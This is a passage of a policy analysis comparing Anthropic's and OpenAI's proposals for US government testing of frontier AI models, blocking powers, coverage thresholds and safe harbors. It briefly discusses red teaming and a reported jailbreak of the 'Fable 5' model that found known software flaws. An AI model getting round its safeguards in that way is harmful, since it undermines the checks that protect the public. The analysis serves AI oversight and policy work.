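Anthropic had been asking for government testing since 2023. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to the same consultation in which OpenAI repeated its licensing proposal, asked the government to fund research on better tests, which NIST could eventually turn into standards. Good tests are expensive to make. One of Anthropic's examples, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias called BBQ, took seven doctoral students and a professor six months to build.

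Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their home governments. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to let outsiders attack it to find flaws, a practice called *red teaming*. NIST could organize this centrally, or researchers could do it through remote access. Anthropic wanted to delay the requirement until good outside testers were available, because almost everyone with the necessary skills worked for AI companies.

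If a model exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic wanted deployment to halt until better ones were developed. The comment left unclear whether the regulator or the company would decide when to resume. The proposal was still an early version of the blocking power Anthropic requested in 2026, and the company's 2025 transparency framework contained nothing like it.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed that a developer first run a fast, automated test that covered many dangers and erred on the side of false alarms. Experts would examine the model closely only if this test flagged a problem, which would keep costs down for most models. Companies and universities would do much of the outside testing. Governments would run a few tests themselves, mainly on national security risks such as biological weapons, where some of the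 relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require outside testing before wide deployment but thought nobody yet knew what standard a model should have to meet.

The same paper proposed more funding for NIST and argued that independent testing capacity would reduce the risk of regulatory capture. Anthropic warned that industry-led consortia might favor rules with high compliance costs, which large companies can afford more easily. By September 2026, Anthropic was working with OpenAI and Google on an industry standards body, so its warning applies to that project.

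In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute could suggest improvements, but the companies did not have to make them. In its March 2025 reply to the White House, Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the institute and build on these agreements. It wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the intelligence and defense agencies, and the government to have classified computers and a team of experts to run them. Anthropic did not ask for the government to have the power to block models that did badly on the tests.

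### OpenAI's design for CAISI

OpenAI included most of Anthropic's 2025 requests in its own blueprint and added a mandatory test. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. Its director reports directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member.
2. CAISI gets the power to hire quickly and pay competitively, similar to what Congress gave the program that subsidizes American chip factories. Engineers from industry can also join the government for temporary tours.
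3. National security agencies lend CAISI staff and data on weapons and cyberattacks, and it gains access to classified computing systems.
4. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI examines what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. Updated versions need another evaluation only if they cross a set threshold.
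5. CAISI recommends changes. The developer decides whether to make them, and publishes the findings and its response.
6. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI did not say how long the deadline should be or who would decide that CAISI was ready to begin. If Congress made CAISI permanent but never funded it properly, the mandatory tests might never start.

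According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman took the same position to Congress that week, urging lawmakers to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject a requirement for approval before release. Three years earlier, he had told senators that he would create an agency that could revoke licenses.

In July, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help prevent harm in advance, so that the country did not have to rely mainly on accountability afterward. This does not fit the blueprint very well, because a developer that rejected CAISI's advice would face bad publicity and, if people were hurt, perhaps lawsuits, which are a form of accountability afterward. In September, Lehane called for standards on when development should stop, but he still referred readers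 to the blueprint for the federal framework, so OpenAI apparently still wanted CAISI's findings to be advisory.

Khan, the think-tank analyst who criticized the order of OpenAI's steps, argued that the company's "mandatory" evaluation was closer to advisory. She thought publicity and later liability would be workable for most of the framework but too weak for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo an epidemic. She also objected to granting automatic permission when CAISI missed its deadline, because the test would then bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. One of her alternatives, giving CAISI a time-limited extension, seems clearly better. It would still protect developers from an endless wait, and they would have less to gain from submitting a model when CAISI was overloaded.

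OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated models in federal agencies would not fill the gap either. It would require a model to undergo a recognized evaluation, but apparently not to do well in it.

### Anthropic's menu of powers

Anthropic offered Congress a menu of options for blocking or deterring unsafe models. Under the main one, an agency would review a developer's published reports and the outside evaluator's findings, and could act if it identified one of four violations:

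- The developer had not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards on.

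Most of the violations listed are procedural, so an official or a judge can check for them without knowing any biology. Only the last is about how dangerous the models are, and Anthropic did not define a "significant" risk.

The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict access to models already in use. Read literally, these remedies would do little to stop the first release of a dangerous model. The finding of risk concerns models "as deployed", and the ban covers "further" ones, so a developer might be able to release a model first and face enforcement afterward. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should be able to block a deployment, so the proposal probably wasn't meant to allow this, but a bill would need clearer wording.

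Anthropic also listed several ways to limit the agency. Congress could require it to go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might issue a temporary order that lapsed unless a court upheld it within a set period, or the court could expedite the case. The agency might also have to apply the same standards to all models with equivalent capabilities, and developers could seek quick judicial review of its decisions.

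Another suggested limit would allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. If CAISI found that a model was extremely dangerous but the developer's chosen evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act on CAISI's finding. It could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company or short of time. Anthropic's ideal was for a government agency to do the evaluator's job, which would remove this problem. But if the same agency both evaluated models and imposed the remedies, the limit would barely restrict it, because its own assessment would count as the required finding.

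Congress could combine these options. Anthropic also said that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and reconsider it as models advanced and outside evaluators improved. A law with modest fines, available only through a court, would fit these options and might not be much stricter than OpenAI's plan. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas on regulation and the economy as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. That was probably true of the strictest options. Six weeks later, however, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

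### A disputed biological finding

Testers might ask a new model for help growing and spreading a dangerous virus, and conclude that, even with its filters on, it would give real help to a competent graduate student. The developer might reply that the information is already in textbooks and that the testers never checked whether a student could carry out the difficult laboratory steps. Both sides could be honest, because it is hard to measure how much a model helps with a weapon when nobody can ethically test the whole process.

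| | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's stricter options | Anthropic's lighter options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | CAISI | An independent evaluator | An independent evaluator |
| Who has the final decision | The developer | The agency, subject to quick judicial review | A court, if the agency sues |
| How fast | Once CAISI reports or its deadline passes | Not specified, but the agency could act directly | Probably weeks or months, unless the court hurries |
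| If the developer releases anyway | It must explain itself and may face lawsuits over any harm | The agency can restrict the model and ban further releases | The developer may pay a fine |
| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | A redacted risk report and the evaluator's review | The same |

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model the day after receiving the report. The blueprint does not specify whether the findings must be public before the release. If the developer released the findings and the model on the same day, outside scientists would have no time to object beforehand.

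Customers might not learn much from the findings. Under both plans, the sensitive details could stay secret, and for a biological weapon those details are most of the evidence. Other scientists would see that the experts disagreed but could not easily tell who was right. Publicity is therefore a weaker check here than for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which anyone can test. It would also depend on customers caring about a danger that mostly threatens other people.

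Anthropic's plan would make the dispute easier for a judge, who might need to decide only whether a qualified evaluator had found a significant risk, not whether the finding was correct. This would be faster, but a mistaken evaluator could stop the release of a safe model. Letting the developer challenge the finding itself would be fairer but slower.

### Delay and the developer's interests

The best reason to leave the decision with the developer is that blocking a useful model also does harm. Lehane argued that defenders of critical infrastructure need the most capable models before attackers get similar ones. The argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology, where defenses take much longer to build.

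Testing does not necessarily delay a release much. Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private groups test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, when the company was already preparing the release. Disagreements and repeated tests would probably cause longer delays. OpenAI often improves a model in small steps after release, so requiring a full evaluation each time could be a real burden. The company's proposed threshold for reevaluation is a sensible answer, and Congress could adopt it together with a power to block releases.

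The main objection to OpenAI's plan is that the developer would judge its own case. It knows more about the model than anyone else, but it loses money and time if it waits. If following CAISI's advice is as costly as OpenAI's September pause, a company has a reason to look for flaws in the advice. A binding decision would partly solve this, since rivals with equally dangerous models would have to wait too.

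### The government's order against Fable 5

A harder objection to a blocking power is that a government could misuse it for political ends. Anthropic experienced something close to this two days after publishing its framework. On June 12, 2026, it received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it shut off both models for every customer. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called these export controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models.

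Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government treated every such jailbreak as grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new.

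Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it stood by its June proposal. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions.

The administration lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work done while the controls were in place as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That standard is much vaguer than a finding about biological weapons or cyberattacks, and an official could use it to justify almost any demand.

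CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributed the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. It reported that CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

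These events weaken the common argument that a tester should be advisory because officials cannot abuse a power they do not have. The administration already had a way to take a model off the market, and it used it without publishing its evidence. OpenAI's blueprint would leave export controls in place, so the government could still use them to cut a developer off from its customers overnight, even if the new law gave the developer the final decision on release.

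Anthropic's proposal might not have prevented the order either. Its limits apply to the new agency, and an administration that disliked them could keep using export controls. To protect developers from arbitrary decisions, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to restrict an American model on these grounds, or at least require similar evidence and court review when officials use other powers.

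### CAISI's money, staff and purpose

A government with good safeguards against abuse could still make bad decisions if its testers were overworked. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest was half of a loan spread over two years. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, considered the budget too small for the tasks the administration had given CAISI.

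Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. The difference in resources may explain this, but CAISI may also have found problems that it could not disclose.

Officials largely agreed that CAISI needed more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte at a January hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The House Science Committee's bill would have provided only $20 million, because a procedural rule kept members from authorizing more.

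Khan expected salaries to be a bigger constraint than computing power, since running a model for a test is much cheaper than training one. Faster hiring would not close the pay gap between government and industry, and it would bring in people who had recently worked for the companies they were testing. OpenAI's blueprint has no rules on recusal or on waiting periods before these staff return to those companies. CAISI would also be learning to evaluate models, certify assessors and measure recursive self-improvement, and new agencies often do badly when they start several unfamiliar jobs at once.

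The administration had meanwhile made CAISI less independent. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward Anthropic. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI did post an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, according to NIST's website, so any halt may not have covered Chinese models or may not have lasted. A halt that covers American models would be a serious problem for OpenAI's plan, because publication is the main pressure on a developer that ignores CAISI's advice.

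CAISI's official purpose was also quite different from what either company wanted. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as helping AI spread through the American economy, supporting its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. An agency with these goals would have some reason to avoid findings that embarrassed an American company. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, once had a similar conflict. The law required it to promote air travel as well as make it safe, until Congress removed the first duty in 1996.

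There was very little public evidence on how long CAISI takes to test an American model. When the administration finalized its voluntary tests in August, an official would not immediately say how the administration would measure or report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the details were still secret in September. Without figures on testing time, Congress could only guess at a reasonable deadline.

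### The record that could settle the dispute

A few years of good records would resolve much of this disagreement. For each model, CAISI would need to record when it received access, when it finished, how serious its findings were, what it recommended and what the developer did. Another competent tester, such as Britain's AISI, would examine some of the same models without seeing CAISI's conclusions.

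If CAISI raised serious objections to five of 40 models and the developers fixed the problem every time, a power to block releases would add little. If developers released two of the five unchanged and the British testers confirmed the danger, OpenAI's plan would look inadequate. If the British testers instead found that CAISI had been wrong about four of the five, the case for letting CAISI block releases would be much weaker.

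Frequent errors would not eliminate the case for letting a government tester stop a release, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. Even if only one in five of its serious biological warnings were right, the tester might still be worth obeying if a false alarm delays a release by a month and a missed danger could kill thousands of people. The same error rate would be unacceptable for minor software flaws. Congress could therefore reasonably make findings on biological weapons binding first and leave others advisory until the tests improve.

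The records should also show whether CAISI treated similar models alike. If it objected to one company's model and passed a rival's with the same capabilities and safeguards, that would be evidence of favoritism or carelessness. The dates would show how often it missed a deadline and whether CAISI caused the delay or the developer was slow to provide access.

An important weakness of such records is that a long period without a catastrophe would not show that the tests worked, because catastrophes are rare. To check the tests, developers could secretly give some test models a harmless skill that is about as hard to detect as a dangerous one, and see whether CAISI finds it. CAISI could publish the results of these trials, along with its dates and error rates, without revealing anything useful about viruses or software flaws.

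## Which companies the rules would bind

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the law to cover the largest developers and exempt startups, but only Anthropic proposed numerical thresholds. The thresholds matter most for Chinese developers, because some of them train very capable models with relatively little computing power and money.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure framework would apply only to large companies developing frontier models. As examples of size thresholds, Anthropic suggested annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development (R&D) or capital spending. It proposed identifying frontier models by computing power, computing cost and performance on evaluations, but gave no numbers for these, so it was unclear exactly which companies the framework would cover.

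In June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering companies that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. It added that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

OpenAI preferred from the start to use capabilities to decide which developers the rules would cover. Its June blueprint would require periodic technical assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", but OpenAI did not specify any thresholds. In September, Lehane wrote that the rules should apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He did not explain whether the rules should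 apply to a laboratory with little money that built one of the most capable systems.

Two existing laws are useful for comparison. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has fairly light duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set this threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

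The EU's AI Act has no financial condition. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the most heavily regulated class (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the same class, and it can change the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

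Anthropic's 2026 test therefore has the same computing threshold as Europe's and the same revenue figure as California's, but unlike California's, it counts only revenue from AI. This would matter for a company like Aramco, which has trained a large model but earns most of its money from oil.

### Estimating training FLOP

Developers often publish the size of a model and of its training data without publishing the computing power they used. Outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

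training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

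6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

Such a model is well above the European threshold but reaches only about a third of California's. The result is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about the same size, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs their active parameter count. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give a figure about 30 times too high and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

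The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the main training run. California's law counts later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic's framework refers only to "training FLOP". Whether later training counts could decide whether a company passes the threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, that comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields and combined them into one, which could easily have used the remaining 3%.

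### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies get all their revenue from AI. Alder, a growing startup, trains the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model above, has $200 million in revenue and spends $300 million on research. Birch, a laboratory with rich investors and few customers, trains a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, has $50 million in revenue and spends $2 billion on research. Cedar sells a small, efficient model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and has $2 billion in revenue.

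| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, company size only | Covered through revenue | Covered through research spending | Covered through revenue |
| Anthropic 2026 | Exempt: too little revenue and research | Covered | Exempt: too little computing power |
| SB 53 | Exempt: too little computing power | Lighter tier only | Exempt: too little computing power |
| EU AI Act, strictest class | Presumed covered | Presumed covered | Exempt unless the Commission designates its model |
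| OpenAI's "handful" | Probably exempt | Probably covered | Depends on what its model can do |

Anthropic's 2025 proposal lacks a model test, and adding one would change which companies it would bind. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt Cedar, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt both Cedar and Alder.

Anthropic's 2026 test covers only Birch because a company must meet both the computing condition and the financial one. If Congress required a company to meet only one of them, the law would also cover Alder because of its model and Cedar because of its revenue. A company could then have to test for catastrophic risks just because it sold a lot of subscriptions to a harmless chatbot.

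The "or" between revenue and research spending has the opposite purpose. It lets Anthropic's test cover Birch through its research spending, even though Birch sells almost nothing. California's test, which relies on revenue, exempts Birch from the heavier duties, so Birch would have to publish a short report about its model but no safety framework. This is a weakness in the California law, because a model can be dangerous long before it earns any money.

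### Where real developers fall

The larger American developers would easily meet the financial condition in Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also spend far more than $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its safety framework under SB 53, so OpenAI evidently considers itself covered by that law too.

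The Chinese developers are harder to place. The table combines Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates with, for newer models, figures from the formula.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | Closed | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Closed | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
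| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | Closed | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | Perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Borderline | No |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Open | At most 4.3 × 10²⁴ before post-training | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Open | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The table's figure for Kimi K3 is a guess that assumes 33 trillion training tokens, as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 104 billion are active. With that many active parameters, training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what it used for Kimi K2. Passing 10²⁶ would take about 160 trillion.

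ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably rich enough to meet Anthropic's financial condition. Z.ai probably did not meet it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in a year as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Judging from Epoch AI's growth estimates, Anthropic probably spent around $7 billion on computing power in 2025, so the other two together probably spent less than $700 million. Even with salaries added, neither is likely to have spent $1 billion on R&D. It is unclear whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had enough revenue or research spending to qualify in 2026.

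Even if the rules covered these companies, an American agency would struggle to collect fines from those with no staff or property in the United States.

### Whether thresholds protect startups

The thresholds exempt most startups. A company that trains only small models falls below every computing threshold. Alder trains a fairly large model, but Anthropic's 2026 test exempts it until its revenue or research spending grows considerably. Raising the revenue threshold from about $100 million to $500 million strengthened this protection.

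Startups that adapt someone else's model are also mostly exempt. In the EU, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California's definition refers to computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so it probably excludes a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. This helps small businesses, but it also means that someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful open model would probably have no duties as a developer.

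The remaining worry is that a startup could take on many duties suddenly when it crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's proposal, Alder would go from no duties to all of them at once. California's lighter tier makes the change more gradual, but that tier depends on computing power, so a company could still reach both tiers in the same year. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. That seems bearable, but the real cost could be higher, especially if outside evaluations delayed a release.

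Comparing companies slightly above a threshold with companies slightly below it would provide better evidence. If the ones above released models much later or spent much more on lawyers and testing, a higher threshold or more gradual duties would help. Regulators could also check whether companies deliberately stay just under the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is suspiciously close to the 10²⁵ limit, but one model could easily be a coincidence. Ten models between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, with very few just above, would be much stronger evidence.

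### Cheap models that could be dangerous

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models. CSIS quotes him as saying, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

Developments in 2026 partly support him. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new model, before post-training, was about as good as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at reasoning, coding and general knowledge. By the formula, it took less than half as much computing power to train. After post-training, it matched closed frontier models on several standard tests of coding and office work, but it was still behind on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, which is what someone would need from a model to make a biological weapon. The evidence that a model trained with less computing power can match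 the frontier is therefore stronger for ordinary programming than for the most dangerous kinds of biology.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. The best open model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, a company that may well be exempt under Anthropic's test. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

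These gaps suggest that thresholds would usually cover the first model with a new dangerous capability but could miss a cheaper model with the same capability about half a year later. The first model's test results would give some warning, which would help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

Lawmakers have tried several ways to cover cheap models. The simplest is Europe's power to designate a smaller model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a lower threshold for distilled models, but legislators removed it. CSIS thought the removal was reasonable, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost only $5 million in computing power if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing power for models over the previous year, so a small company's cheap model would still be exempt.

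California's legislators did the opposite and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on the state keeping its definition of the frontier current.

The department's instructions, set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, show why no single measure is ideal. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check:

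- **Computing power** is easy for a developer to predict but hard for outsiders to verify. When Epoch AI inferred it from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. CSIS lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as above 10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate was 6.4 × 10²⁵.
- **Revenue** is the easiest to verify, since accountants already audit it, but it has little to do with danger.
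- **Capability** is closest to what the law is trying to control, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

A sensible compromise would be to use a computing-power threshold to decide which companies must test their models, and to let an agency add a model below the threshold when tests show that it is dangerous.

Government testers could assess how serious the gap is without the developers' cooperation, at least for open models, by downloading models trained with less and more than 10²⁵ FLOP and giving them the same biological and cybersecurity tests. The threshold would be too high if models below it reached a dangerous level within a few months of the frontier, and adequate if they took several years.

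### Rivals and open models

A threshold can also help or harm particular competitors. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the clearest example, competes directly with the best American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, and that Moonshot did not price it as a discount product. Yet Moonshot is probably exempt from SB 53 under the law's computing-power threshold, and may be exempt from Anthropic's proposal under its financial threshold.

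This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic chose its thresholds to hold back rivals. A company that wanted to burden Moonshot or Z.ai would leave out the financial condition, as the EU does. But the exemptions do not cover Meta and Nvidia, which have both published the weights of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and are large enough for Anthropic's rules to apply. Regulators would have more reason to block an open model before release, since they could not recall it afterward. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so this part of its proposal would be less of a burden on it than on Meta.

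OpenAI tried to avoid this problem. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. That was true, but a rule also has to deal with the exceptions, and Lehane expected open models to increasingly approach the frontier.

His "handful" of laboratories could mean two things. If the rules always apply to the few best models, a follower could release one as dangerous as last year's leading model and remain exempt. If they apply above a fixed level of capability, they would eventually cover the followers too, and the handful would grow. A fixed computing threshold would also cover more models over time. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed capability level is better for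 safety, as long as the government raises it over time, roughly as in OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal.

OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated frontier systems in federal agencies would affect foreign developers through their customers. The ban would cover the whole system, including its safeguards, not just the underlying model. If an American company ran Kimi K3 on its own servers and sold access to the government, it would presumably have to get its version evaluated, even though Moonshot trained the model. A large cloud provider could afford the evaluation more easily than a small one.

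A researcher could test whether a threshold shields particular rivals by listing every developer whose models reach the same score on tests of dangerous capabilities and marking which ones are exempt. Moving the thresholds, for instance from $500 million to $100 million in revenue or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, would then show which developers become covered or exempt. The threshold would be working as intended if the exempt companies mostly had weak models, but if several had models as dangerous as the ones it covered, Congress should ask whoever proposed the number to justify it.

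## Liability limits and safe harbors

Companies that accept new legal duties usually ask for something in return. OpenAI and Google requested or supported three kinds of protection in 2025 and 2026, and people often call all of them safe harbors:

- **A liability shield** blocks injured people's lawsuits or makes them much harder to win.
- **Relief by agreement** frees a developer from state safety rules because it has signed an agreement with a federal agency.
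- **Recognition** lets a developer satisfy one government's rules by satisfying another government's similar rules.

A liability shield limits victims' ability to recover damages. Relief granted by agreement or by recognizing compliance with another standard mainly limits what a state regulator can require, and it does little harm if the substitute is as strict as the rule it replaces.

### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

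Under the voluntary testing partnership that OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025, participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption" from state regulations on frontier model security. They would also get an easier path to government contracts, classified information about threats, and strong protection for anything they told the government. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the protections as part of the incentive to join.

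The word "including" suggests preemption was only one of the protections, but OpenAI named no others. Its example of a state rule was SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over serious harm. Preempting laws of that kind would not affect lawsuits brought by injured people themselves. But OpenAI also complained about the uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes", which could include ordinary injury law.

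Federal preemption normally displaces a state law for everyone. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would apply only to companies that take part in federal testing, and the others would still have to follow state laws. This gives companies a reason to join but not to make their models safer, because they would earn the protection by taking the tests, regardless of the results.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

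Five months later, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI made a similar request to the state. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Newsom to consider a frontier developer compliant with California's requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

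OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it already worked with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both grounds without doing anything new.

The European option was fairly reasonable because the code shares many of SB 53's requirements, including safety frameworks and incident reports, and a company gains little by writing up the same tests in two formats. But under the code, developers mostly send their documents to European officials, while SB 53 has them publish, so Californians could have learned less if companies had used the option.

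The federal option was much weaker. A CAISI agreement gives government testers access to models but does not require the company to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, or follow the testers' advice. Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot. That is a reason to have both federal tests and state disclosure, since neither can replace the other.

Under both options, the developer would qualify by signing. Lehane did not say what should happen if a company signed the European code and then broke it. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, nomadsvagabonds called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the regulator that suited it best. This is a fair description of the federal option but a less fair one of the European option, because the code is stricter than SB 53 in some ways.

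Lehane mentioned liability only once, when he warned against a regime that would push small developers and startups out of California. He did not ask the state to protect OpenAI from lawsuits.

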